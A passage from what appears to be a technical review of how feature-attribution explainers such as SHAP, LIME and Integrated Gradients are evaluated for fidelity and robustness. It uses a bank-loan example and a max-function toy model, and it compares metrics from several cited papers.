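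- The explainer is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output.
- The explainer is linear, meaning that if a model simply adds up separate effects, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.
- The baseline includes something outside the small range that the user is asking about. One training example is enough.
- The family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way near the applicant and another way elsewhere.

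SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, are complete and linear. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the last condition, but linear models do not.

The theorem concerns any rule that uses only the importance score to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Let its sensitivity be the probability that it correctly detects a fall, and its specificity the probability that it correctly detects a rise, each for the least favourable model. Then

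$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and so already does as well as the theorem allows.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the applicant's credit score is 1 and the baseline is 0, so completeness fixes the importance at $f(1)-f(0)$. One model is $f(x)=0.5x$, which rises everywhere. Another rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 0.7 at $x=0.8$, then falls through 0.5 at $x=1$ to 0.3 at $x=1.2$. Both give the feature an importance of 0.5, so nobody can tell from the importance which model the bank uses, even though a slightly higher credit score helps under the first and hurts under the second.

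This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP usually fails. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested neural networks on eight real datasets, changing one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing, both at finding the direction that would raise the output and at identifying features the model was sensitive to. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was comparable to guessing on images.

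They advise users to define the task first. If the task is to find out whether a higher credit score would help an applicant, the simplest approach is to change the score and run the model again, which they found can outperform many complicated explainers. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticises them for offering only negative results about feature attribution, and proposes attributing importance to groups of features. The criticism is fair if the goal is a better importance list, but less fair if the goal is to answer the applicant's question, since rerunning the model does that.

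The theorem supports starting with the purpose more strongly than it supports using many criteria. If the task is precise enough, a team may need only one direct test.

### When criteria conflict

Some criteria conflict by definition. The bank's two-item list was sparse because it left out 23 features, and adding them would make it complete but hard to read. Likewise, the constant list from earlier is perfectly robust only because it doesn't depend on the model.

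Explainers with good fidelity often do well on other criteria too. In Fel and colleagues' experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the explainers RISE and Grad-CAM both had good fidelity, and RISE also did well on two other criteria, MeGe and ReCo. These extra scores helped to separate RISE from Grad-CAM, and Fel and colleagues preferred RISE.

Plausibility and fidelity conflict when the model is flawed. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), proposes testing explanations for medical devices in a fixed order, first for consistency under small input changes, then for plausibility, fidelity and usefulness to clinicians. The paper tested the first three criteria on two explainers of a model that finds lesions in synthetic mammograms. Ablation CAM, which removes parts of the model to see what matters, scored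 higher than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity.

But Lago and colleagues also describe a flawed classifier that uses patient information in the image background to identify sick patients. An explanation that highlights the background would have high fidelity and low plausibility. Because they test plausibility before fidelity, reviewers could reject this explanation without checking its fidelity, and so discard the evidence that the model was flawed. An auditor should test fidelity first, or at least keep implausible explanations for inspection.

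### Three ways to combine scores

A team that measures several criteria still has to choose an explainer. The table shows invented scores for four explainers, where 1 is best and robustness means stability under small input changes. The last three columns are weighted sums of these scores, with the weights listed in the order fidelity, robustness, sparsity.

| Explainer | Fidelity | Robustness | Sparsity | Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
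|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | **0.72** | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.64 | **0.76** | 0.60 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.58 | **0.74** |
| D | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

A, B and C each rank first under a different set of weights, with the same scores throughout. An auditor might choose the first set, and a bank writing to its customers might choose the last. The weights are a judgement about the purpose and can't be derived from measurements of the explainers.

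Weighted sums have a less obvious problem if the metrics use different scales. A common solution is to rescale each metric so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1, but a developer could then change the winner just by adding a bad competitor. With equal weights, B beats A by 1.58 to 1.25 after rescaling. Adding a useless explainer that scores 0.50 on fidelity, 0 on robustness and 0.30 on sparsity stretches the robustness scale. This narrows B's lead on that metric, and A wins by 1.67 to 1.58.

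Rank aggregation uses only the order of the candidates on each criterion. In a Borda count with four candidates, first place earns three points, second place two and third place one. B wins with 7 points, A and D get 4, and C gets 3. This avoids the problem of scales but ignores the size of each gap. A's lead of 0.30 over B on fidelity counts for one place, the same as B's lead of 0.05 over D.

In *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025) use these methods to merge explanations instead of picking one. For each prediction, they run LIME, SHAP and Anchors (which produces if-then rules) and score each result on faithfulness, stability and complexity. An algorithm turns the scores into a weight for each explainer. A feature earns 1 point from an explainer that ranks it first, 1/4 for second place and 1/9 for third, and its place in the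 merged ranking depends on the weighted sum of these points. On five datasets, the best candidates were TOPSIS for setting the weights and this weighted sum for merging the rankings. TOPSIS favours options close to the best value on every metric and far from the worst.

They aim only for a merged explanation that is not the worst on any metric. Merging assumes that the explainers measure the same thing. If LIME and SHAP disagree because they define importance differently, the combined ranking may not match either definition. Their complexity score is also limited because it depends only on the ranks and the number of features. Any two lists of the same length without ties get the same score, even if one puts nearly all the importance on a single feature.

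The third method keeps every explainer that no other beats on all criteria. In the table, B beats D on all three, so the method removes only D. This method needs no weights, and adding a useless explainer doesn't affect which others are kept. However, it leaves the final choice to a person, and it removes fewer explainers as the list of criteria grows. If the criteria were unrelated, the chance that one explainer beats another on all of them would be 1 in 8 with three criteria and 1 in 4,096 with twelve.

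### Weights taken from the law

A team could take its weights from a legal requirement instead of its own preferences. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, decided which properties each of the Act's explanation duties requires. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. They rated ten explainers from 1 to 5 on each property, took weighted averages within faithfulness, robustness and complexity, and averaged the three results. An explainer scores 0 if it gives the wrong kind of explanation, such as a summary of the whole model when the law requires an explanation of one decision.

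Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. Sovrano and colleagues read the article as requiring faithfulness, stability and sparsity, and partly requiring resistance to manipulation. The table shows the results of applying their ratings to three explainers.

| Explainer | Faithfulness | Robustness | Sparsity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
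| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

These numbers are expert ratings, not test results. Sovrano and colleagues asked ChatGPT for initial ratings, then revised all of them after consulting the literature. They say the ratings are meaningful only relative to the explainers in the study, and that a high score does not prove legal compliance. The scale also makes weak explainers look better than they are, because it converts a rating of 1, which means the property is absent, to 0.20.

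Sovrano and colleagues checked the scores by raising or lowering all the legal weights together by up to 0.2, and the rankings did not change. This check did not test the more doubtful choices. SHAP's top ratings for faithfulness assume exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful. If those two ratings were 3 instead of 5, SHAP's overall score would be 0.67 and Anchors would rank above it. Anchors would also rank above SHAP with the original ratings if sparsity counted for half of the total instead of a third.

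Bilodeau and colleagues' results also give a reason to question SHAP's first place. An applicant may want an explanation partly to find out what she could change, and the researchers found that SHAP was close to guessing on that question for neural networks. A legal score could include this purpose, but only if it tested whether the explanation answers the applicant's question.

### Choosing the metric that flatters

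The more criteria there are, the easier it is for a developer to find one that makes its explainer look good. If a developer compares five equally good explainers, including its own, on twelve unrelated metrics, the chance that its own comes first on at least one is $1-(4/5)^{12}$, or 93%. Real metrics overlap, which lowers the figure, but each also has settings the developer can adjust. Quantus warns that results can depend heavily on how the tester perturbs the input, whether they normalise the scores, and whether they keep the sign of negative importances.

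Supporters of a wider set can reply that teams should set the purpose, metrics, settings and pass marks before seeing any results. Sovrano and colleagues suggest fixing the minimum for each legal property before engineers select an explainer. Lago and colleagues would define and justify thresholds separately for each medical application and publish the results on a standard scorecard. Quantus recommends including a random explanation as a control, which would expose a metric that gives high scores to anything.

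Fixing the criteria in advance prevents a developer from choosing them to suit the results, but the developer could still choose a convenient purpose. A lender could declare that its explanations are meant to reassure customers, and then pass by showing that customers feel reassured. An auditor or regulator would therefore have to set or approve the purpose. Teams also need to keep some metrics out of development. Nauta and colleagues see promise in training models to score well on explanation metrics, but a metric used in training is no longer an independent check.

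Limiting everyone to fidelity and robustness would not solve the problem either, because a developer who may choose the measure and its settings can still pick whichever gives the best results. In the max example, two fidelity metrics favored different methods: Shapley values had the best correlation score, and single removal had the best infidelity score.

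## Whether fidelity can be measured when the right answer is unknown

Nobody knows the correct feature importances for the models that most need explaining. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call this a paradox, because grading an explanation requires precise knowledge of the model, and people want explanations because they lack that knowledge. Fidelity metrics therefore use a stand-in for the right answer, usually the change in the model's output when a tester changes the input. The tester chooses which changes to make, and that choice can determine which explainer scores best.

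### How the perturbation picks the winner

At $(1.00,\,0.99)$, the earlier model $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ has gradient $(1,0)$ and Shapley values $(0.505,0.495)$, and single removal gives $(0.01,0)$. Infidelity is the squared difference between the change in output that an explanation implies and the actual change. If a tester removes whole features one at a time, the mean infidelity is 0.490 for the gradient and 0.245 for the Shapley values, which makes the Shapley values twice as good by this test.

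Suppose the tester lowers $x_1$ by only 0.005. The output falls by 0.005, exactly as the gradient implies. The Shapley value of 0.505 is the credit for moving $x_1$ from 0 to 1.00, so it implies a drop of 0.505 per unit. For this change, that is a drop of about 0.0025, half the real one. The table shows what each explanation implies for three sizes of change, with the most accurate in bold.

| $x_1$ lowered by | Actual drop in output | Gradient | Shapley value | Single removal |
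|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.005 | **0.005** | 0.0025 | 0.00005 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | **0.0101** | 0.0002 |
| 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.505 | **0.01** |

The gradient is most accurate for changes up to about 0.013, the Shapley value for changes between about 0.013 and about 0.039, and single removal for larger changes. The model and the three lists are the same in every case.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) show in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that this is a general problem. They prove that eight popular explainers all fit a linear model to $f$ in some neighbourhood of the input, and differ only in the neighbourhood and in how they measure error. LIME and Kernel SHAP switch off random sets of features, with different weights. Occlusion, their name for single removal, switches off one feature at a time. The plain gradient uses noise that shrinks to zero.

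They then prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the set of simple models an explainer can choose from, and let $\ell$ be the error. The best that any one of them can do across all inputs is

$$d(f,\mathcal{G})=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\,\max_{x}\,\ell(f,g,x).$$

However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$ in some other neighbourhood. In the max example, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.01, removing $x_2$ by 0, and removing both by 1.00. Any pair of importance scores is off by at least 0.33 on at least one of these drops.

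The bad neighbourhood in the theorem may be one that nobody cares about. Han and colleagues' experiments are more worrying because they used two common perturbations. They explained 100 predictions of a neural network trained to predict life expectancy from 20 features, then either set the lowest-ranked features to zero or added random noise to them. If an explanation is good, either change should have little effect on the output. With zeros, the best explainers were LIME, Kernel SHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. With noise, the best were the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with other models and with data on home-equity loans.

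*Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) argues that if a metric measures error in a neighbourhood of synthetic inputs, somebody can build an explainer that minimises that error and so scores best by definition. With random Gaussian noise and squared error, for instance, the best-scoring explainer is a version of LIME. The paper concludes that such metrics may just favour particular explainers.

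That objection is serious only if the neighbourhood was chosen for convenience rather than to suit the reader's question. If an applicant wants to know how a slightly higher credit score would affect her application, the explainer that best predicts the effects of small changes should rank first.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reaches a similar view by comparing infidelity with two metrics from text classification. Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the features in the explanation are kept, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those features are removed, so higher is better. Suppose an explanation of the max example names only $x_1$. Keeping only $x_1$ leaves the output at 1.00, so sufficiency is perfect. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by just 0.01, so comprehensiveness is very poor.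 Both results are correct because $x_1$ is enough to produce the output but is hardly needed for it.

The paper proves that any two of these three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A list of importances doesn't specify what is being claimed about the model, and each metric tests a different claim, so the paper argues that the disagreement isn't measurement error.

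If that is right, we can measure fidelity without knowing any "correct" list, as long as we first state the question the list should answer. An infidelity score for changes of 0.005 directly measures how well the list predicts the effects of changes that size, but it doesn't measure fidelity in general.

### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline matters as much as the size of the change. Suppose a bank's model takes two points off an applicant's score for every €1,000 of debt, and approves a woman largely because she has none. If the baseline is zero, removing her debt changes nothing, so any explanation that ranks debt first will score badly on a deletion test. If the baseline is the average debt, say €10,000, the same removal lowers her score by 20 points and confirms the explanation. The same problem occurs in images when the baseline is black, because blacking out a black object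 has no effect.

Sometimes the setting narrows the choice. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* discusses the notices in which American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. The official interpretation of the rules gives two examples of how to find these reasons. A lender can compare the applicant with the average of everyone who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or with the average of all applicants. Someone whose income is typical of people who barely passed, but well below the overall average, could get different reasons from the two comparisons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a third option, computing Shapley values relative to the profile of an approved applicant. The rules do not require any one method.

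Researchers disagree about whether the test should use the same baseline as the explainer. Cai and colleagues think it should, because most importance scores only have meaning relative to a baseline. Rawal and colleagues think a metric should not share the assumptions of the explainers it evaluates. Both have a point, because testing with a shared baseline shows whether the explainer calculated its scores well, but not whether the baseline suits the reader. The sensible approach is to choose the baseline based on the reader's question first, then use it in both the explainer and the test.

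### Inputs the model has never seen

A deletion test also assumes that the model's output is still meaningful after the removal. If a tester sets an applicant's income to zero but leaves her monthly mortgage payment at €1,500, the model has to score a kind of applicant that was probably not in its training data. Photographs with squares blacked out pose the same problem. The output may fall because important information is missing or because the model behaves erratically on such inputs, and the test score does not distinguish between the two.

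Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) found in *F-Fidelity* that an ordinary removal metric sometimes scored completely random explainers above ones that matched the known answer. Cai and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wang, who optimised the deletion score directly and obtained removal orders that changed the prediction as much as possible but did not describe the model's behaviour.

### Retraining the model

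In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed a fix called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). As in López González's later test, the tester removes the top-ranked features from every image, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. The new model has trained on damaged images, so they no longer confuse it. If its accuracy is much lower than the original's, the explainer must have found the informative features. Surprisingly, many popular explainers did no better than random rankings.

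One reason to doubt that result is that ROAR retrains the model, so it tests a different model from the one being explained. Suppose a bank's records contain both monthly and annual income, and its model uses only the monthly figure. A correct explanation identifies monthly income as important. When ROAR removes monthly income and retrains the model, the new model uses annual income instead and loses no accuracy, so the correct explanation scores as badly as a useless one.

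Cai and colleagues identify a less obvious distortion, which they call the Sign issue. ROAR removes the features with the highest importance first, so features with large negative importance stay in the image, and these can reveal a lot about the right answer. Suppose a classifier chooses between wolf, husky and cat, and each starts with a score of 0 and a probability of 33%. Pointed ears add 1 to the score for wolf and 2 to the score for husky. The probability of wolf falls to 24%, so the ears get a negative importance for "wolf", even though they raise its score and reduce the probability of cat to 9%. ROAR leaves the ears in the image, and the retrained model learns to use them.

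Their solution is to keep the top-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain, so that higher accuracy now indicates a better ranking. They compared this test with ROAR on three datasets of small images, with 90% of the features removed. Under ROAR, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random, and Integrated Gradients came first of the three on one dataset and last on another. Under the new test, Integrated Gradients did best on all three datasets.

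Retraining is slow, so they also tried fine-tuning only the last layer of the original model. This can be about 100 times faster, and the result stays closer to the model being explained. They tested both keeping the top-ranked features and removing the features with the largest absolute importances. The table shows the area between the two accuracy curves. A score near zero means that the explainer doesn't distinguish relevant features from irrelevant ones.

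| Model and images | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 26.0 | 39.5 | 72.5 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR10 | −1.4 | 5.2 | 20.0 |
| EfficientNet, STL10 | −0.4 | 0.9 | 21.7 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 2.8 | 9.6 | 21.5 |
| SwinT, ImageNet | −5.0 | 14.4 | 3.3 |

Cai and colleagues expected Integrated Gradients to win because of its theory, and they treat the fact that it usually does as evidence for the test. This is partly circular, because nobody would need the test if the theory already showed which explainer was best. The last row is somewhat reassuring because it shows that Integrated Gradients can lose.

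One of the two possible reasons they suggest for that loss is that interacting features cancel out. Their example is $f=(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives both features 0, although removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. They recommend averaging over several paths from the baseline to the input, but this would not help here. The contributions must add up to zero and the two features are interchangeable, so any average that treats them equally gives both zero. The Shapley values are zero too. Whether this counts as a failure again depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

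Zheng and colleagues, crediting Rong and colleagues, describe another weakness of retraining, which is that the pattern of removed pixels can itself reveal the class. If an explainer removes pixels in the shape of a 7, the retrained model can identify the 7 from the shape of the hole. This makes an explainer look worse than it is in ROAR, which removes the top-ranked features, but better than it is in a test that keeps them. For example, an explainer could keep the top left corner of every picture the model classifies as a dog and the top right corner of every picture it classifies as a cat, and the retrained model could learn the classes just from which corner was kept.

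### Fine-tuning on random gaps

F-Fidelity is designed to prevent this leak. The tester fine-tunes the model once, on inputs with random parts missing, without using any explainer's output. The gaps therefore carry no information about the class, and the tester can use the same fine-tuned model for every explainer in the comparison.

During the test, the metric removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, and never more than the model got used to losing. If an input has $n$ parts, the explanation covers $s$ of them, and fine-tuning removed up to a share $\beta$ of the input, then the share of the explanation to remove is

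$$\alpha^{+}=\min\bigl(\alpha,\ \beta n/s\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is the share that the tester would otherwise have chosen. For example, if an image has 1,000 patches, the explanation covers 400 and $\beta$ is 10%, the test removes at most 100 of the 400, however large $\alpha$ is. The score is the loss of accuracy, averaged over many inputs. A second version removes patches from outside the explanation, where the loss should be small.

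Zheng and colleagues also tested F-Fidelity without knowing the correct importances. They took a good explainer and made it worse in steps by adding random errors, so they knew in advance how the resulting explainers should rank. They report that F-Fidelity recovered this ranking better than earlier metrics did on images, time series and text.

This is good evidence that F-Fidelity can detect noise in an explanation, but weaker evidence that it can show which of two clean explanations is better. In the max example, neither the gradient nor the Shapley values are a damaged copy of the other. The fine-tuned model also differs slightly from the original. If the bank's model relies on income and is fine-tuned with income sometimes missing, it may learn to use savings instead, and a correct explanation of the original would then score too low.

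### Testing on real inputs only

Rawal and colleagues' metric, AXE, avoids strange inputs by never changing an input. For each case, it takes the $n$ features that the explanation ranks highest, finds the $k$ real data points most similar to the case on those features alone, and checks whether the model's prediction for the case can be correctly inferred from its predictions for those points. The score is the share of cases in which it can.

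In one illustration, a model predicts yes whenever $x_1$ is positive and ignores $x_2$. The data form four clusters around the points $(\pm2,\pm2)$. For a point at $(2,2)$, nearly all neighbours with a similar $x_1$ are also predicted yes, so an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first scores about 1. Neighbours with a similar $x_2$ are split evenly between yes and no, so an explanation that ranks $x_2$ first scores about 0.5. PGI, a metric that adds noise to the top-ranked features and measures the change in output, is zero for both explanations until the noise is wide enough to cross the boundary two units away.

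A further test of AXE used an attack that hides discrimination from LIME or SHAP, so that the explainer attributes decisions based on race or sex to a harmless feature. A good metric should score the accurate explanation above the false one. Across ten set-ups with credit and criminal-justice data, AXE did so in all ten, PGI in seven, and PGU, which adds noise to the low-ranked features instead, in three.

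This result is valuable to auditors, but the test favored AXE because the attack makes the model behave differently on synthetic inputs, which AXE doesn't use.

A drawback of AXE is that it gives high scores to features that predict the model's output, whether or not the model uses them. In the earlier example, the lender's model uses only income, which has a correlation of 0.8 with neighbourhood income. If the model approves everyone with above-average income, an explanation that wrongly names neighbourhood income would score about 0.80 with many neighbours, compared with nearly 1 for the right explanation. If the two features were perfectly correlated, the two explanations would get the same score. Real data alone can't show which of the two the model uses, so an applicant who wants to know would need a test that changes one feature and leaves the other alone.

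### Tests of the metrics themselves

Several groups have examined whether fidelity metrics are trustworthy. In 2020, Tomsett and colleagues applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the science of measuring abilities and traits. In that field, a questionnaire is suspect if items meant to measure the same trait give unrelated answers. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reports that they found metrics for image explanations do not measure the same notion of fidelity. According to *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024), Tomsett and colleagues checked two metrics, a deletion test that averages the fall in output and a correlation between importances and changes in output, and both failed.

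In 2023, Hedström and colleagues turned a similar set of conditions into graded scores and applied them to ten fidelity metrics. Pixel Flipping, a deletion test, did best but was not perfect. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues object that both projects depend on assumptions about how a good metric behaves, and that the assumptions differ between the two.

They wanted to test metrics against a known answer instead, so they used decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no checks that anyone can read. They trained one tree on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. Both trees predicted a number calculated from how many of each shape an image contained. For each of 2,000 other images, the "perfect" explanation listed the pixels the tree checked, weighted by an impurity measure that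 reflects how well a check sorts the training data.

| Metric | Score they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues tested four fidelity metrics, including Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate, which compare importances with changes in output, and Region Perturbation, which is a deletion test. None of the four gave the expected score, and they concluded that current metrics are "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They say that all four did worse on textured images, where blacking out pixels creates stranger inputs, but Region Perturbation's score rose slightly.

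The study does not support such a sweeping conclusion, because its known answer is questionable. The list of pixels is right, but the weights may not match the pixels' effects on the output. A check can sort the training data very well and still make no difference to the output for a particular image, if both its branches lead to the same number. A metric that gives this answer an imperfect score may therefore be working properly.

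The expected scores are also too strict. Suppose we measure infidelity in the max example by removing $x_1$, $x_2$ or both, with equal probability. The lowest possible score is then 0.109, for the list $(0.34,0.33)$, which none of the three explainers returns. Interactions in a model can make a perfect score impossible, and decision trees contain many of them. The most useful finding is that Infidelity varied widely, from 0 to 481 on the black backgrounds alone, so its average is a poor guide to a typical explanation.

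The weights of a linear model seem to be a safer known answer. But Rawal and colleagues point out that benchmarks often compare only the order or the signs of the importances. An explanation then gets the same score whether the weights are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature is negligible in one model and nearly as important as the first in the other. Comparing the sizes as well would solve this. Rawal and colleagues also object to using the same list of weights for every applicant, as Dai and colleagues did, because a feature's importance also depends on its value for that applicant.

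Chan and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, ask for less than a full known answer. They define a metric's *diagnosticity* as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher,

$$D(F)=P\bigl(u\succ_F v \mid u\succ v\bigr),$$

where $u\succ v$ means that $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that the metric $F$ ranks it higher. To get pairs with a known order, they set explanations from real explainers against random ones. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best among the metrics they compared. Beating a random list is a low bar, however, and a metric could pass every time without being able to rank two serious explainers.

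Tests on language models suggest that the problem is not limited to feature importance. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations in ordinary language, using common-sense questions and four language models. On average, the metrics disagreed on 48% of the explanations, almost as often as two coin tosses would (50%). The rate ranged from 36% with Mistral-7B to 54% with Llama-70B. One metric was more lenient, which accounts for some of the disagreement, but in nearly a third of the disagreements only the stricter metric passed the explanation.

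### Whether results from simple models carry over

The right answer is known mainly for simple models, so developers would like to validate a metric on those and then trust it on complex ones. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) built a procedure on this idea in *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*. They train a decision tree and read off the features it used for each prediction. They then treat the tree as a black box while they adjust a deletion-style metric, and apply the adjusted metric to a real black box. Yet they also warn that an explainer with high fidelity on a simple model may not have it on a complex one, so their procedure depends on metrics transferring from simple to complex models better than explainers do.

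Simple models are useful for finding bad metrics, because infidelity is calculated the same way whatever the model, and a metric that fails with four features is unlikely to work with four thousand. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues make a similar point about explainers. They say data with known answers can identify incorrect methods but can't confirm that a method is correct.

A pass on the simplest models shows little, because they lack the properties that make metrics disagree. Take $f=2x_1+x_2$ at $(1,1)$, with a baseline of zero. The gradient, the Shapley values and single removal all give $(2,1)$, and all three have zero infidelity for a change of any size. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't constrain explanations here, because a linear explanation can match the model everywhere. A developer who validated infidelity on this model would learn nothing about the choice of perturbation, which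 determined the result in the max example. Unusual inputs wouldn't cause problems either, because a linear model follows the same rule however far it gets from its training data.

Benchmarks built on explicit formulas, such as *XAI-Units*, can do better because a formula can include a maximum or a product. But somebody still has to choose which list of importance scores counts as correct, and for the max example it could be $(1,0)$, $(0.505,0.495)$ or $(0.01,0)$. A metric's agreement with the benchmark therefore shows only that the two use the same definition of importance.

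Researchers could get better evidence by moving from simple models to complex ones in steps. They could start with a formula whose important features are known and train a large network to imitate it on realistic data. If the network matches the formula both on the data and on the changes that the reader asks about, the correct list of features is the same for both, so a sound metric should rank a set of explanations in the same order for both. If the metric ranks them differently, the cause must be the network's behavior on other inputs that the test creates. Repeating this with more features, stronger correlations and more interactions would show where the metric becomes unreliable, and a developer could then check whether the bank's model is beyond that point.

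The strongest evidence would come from tests on the complex model itself. Researchers could add a small watermark to the training images of one class, and confirm that the network relies on it by adding it to new images and then removing it. A good metric should score explanations that highlight the watermark above those that don't. Researchers could also test whether explanations with higher scores better predict how the model responds to changes that the metric never used, such as the change in debt the applicant asked about. Zheng and colleagues' damaged explainers are a step in this direction, because they test a metric directly on the complex network without requiring the correct importances.

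## Whether a good explanation has to be stable

A fidelity metric compares an explanation with the model's behavior, while a robustness metric compares it only with another explanation. A robustness score therefore measures how much the explanation changed, but not whether it should have changed that much.

Suppose a bank's model rejects two loan applicants who differ only by €10 in income. If the bank tells one that her debt was the main reason and tells the other that it was her postcode, both have grounds to doubt the explanations. Yeh and colleagues add that unstable explanations may be easier to attack, and that stability is one form of simplicity. They also give two arguments against requiring stability. The model may behave differently for the two applicants, and an explanation that stayed the same would then be wrong about at least one of them. Some explainers also report slopes,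 and the slope of a function can change much faster than the function does.

### The jump in the max example

The gradient of the earlier example, $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$, is $(1,0)$ at the input $(1.00,0.99)$ and $(0,1)$ at $(0.99,1.00)$, which gives a Lipschitz ratio of 100. The ratio would be 1,000 if the two features differed by 0.001 instead of 0.01, and it grows without limit as the difference approaches zero.

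When $x_1\ge x_2\ge 0$, the Shapley values are $(x_1-x_2/2,\;x_2/2)$. They change smoothly up to the tie at $x_1=x_2$, where they match the values from the other side. For any two non-negative input points, the Euclidean distance between their Shapley values is therefore at most about 1.14 times the distance between the points.

How stable an explanation appears depends on how the tester measures the change. Yeh and colleagues scale every explanation to length 1 before calculating sensitivity, so that explainers that produce large numbers are not at a disadvantage. Other researchers compare only the feature rankings. The table shows all three measures.

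| Explainer | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) | Lipschitz ratio | Ratio after scaling | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 | 100 | −1 |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 | 1.4 | −1 |
| Single removal | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 1 | 100 | −1 |

Before scaling, single removal is as stable as the Shapley values, but after scaling it is as unstable as the gradient. Measured by rank correlation, all three methods are as unstable as possible, even though each Shapley value changed by only 0.01.

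If the reader wants to know the effect of small changes, the gradient's jump correctly describes the model. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.005 lowers the output by 0.005 at $(1.00,0.99)$ and has no effect at $(0.99,1.00)$. The gradient is right at both inputs, which would be impossible without the jump. If the reader wants to know the effect of lowering $x_1$ by 1.00, the gradient implies a drop of 1.00 at the first input and none at the second. The actual drops are 0.01 and zero, so nearly all of the jump is an error.

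A change in an explanation is therefore warranted if the effects it implies change as much as the model's real effects do. Yeh and colleagues prove a bound that connects the two. Let $A$ be how much the implied drop changes between neighbouring inputs, and let $B$ and $B'$ be how much the model's output changes between them, before and after the perturbation. Then at one of the inputs or more,

$$\mathrm{INFD}\ \ge\ \Bigl(\frac{A-B-B'}{2}\Bigr)^2$$

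whenever $A$ is larger than $B+B'$. For these two inputs and a change of 1.00, $A=1$, $B=0$ and $B'=0.01$, so the gradient must have an infidelity of at least 0.245 at one of them. (It is 0.98 at the first.) For a change of 0.005, $A$ and $B'$ are both 0.005, and the bound falls to zero.

The bound also shows that robustness alone can't determine whether an explanation is good. A tester has to look at the model's output to find out whether a jump in the explanation was warranted, which amounts to testing fidelity at two neighbouring inputs.

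### Attempts to separate the explainer from the model

In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that common robustness metrics penalize explainers for the weaknesses of models. Testers often create "similar" images by adding a little noise, but the model may not treat them as similar. In one of the paper's examples, random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class of about half the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. A test on those copies would often compare explanations of different predictions.

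They propose that $\tilde{x}$ counts as similar to $x$ only if the model gives the two inputs similar scores as well:

$$|F_y(x)-F_y(\tilde{x})|\le\delta\quad\text{and}\quad\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert_2\le\rho.$$

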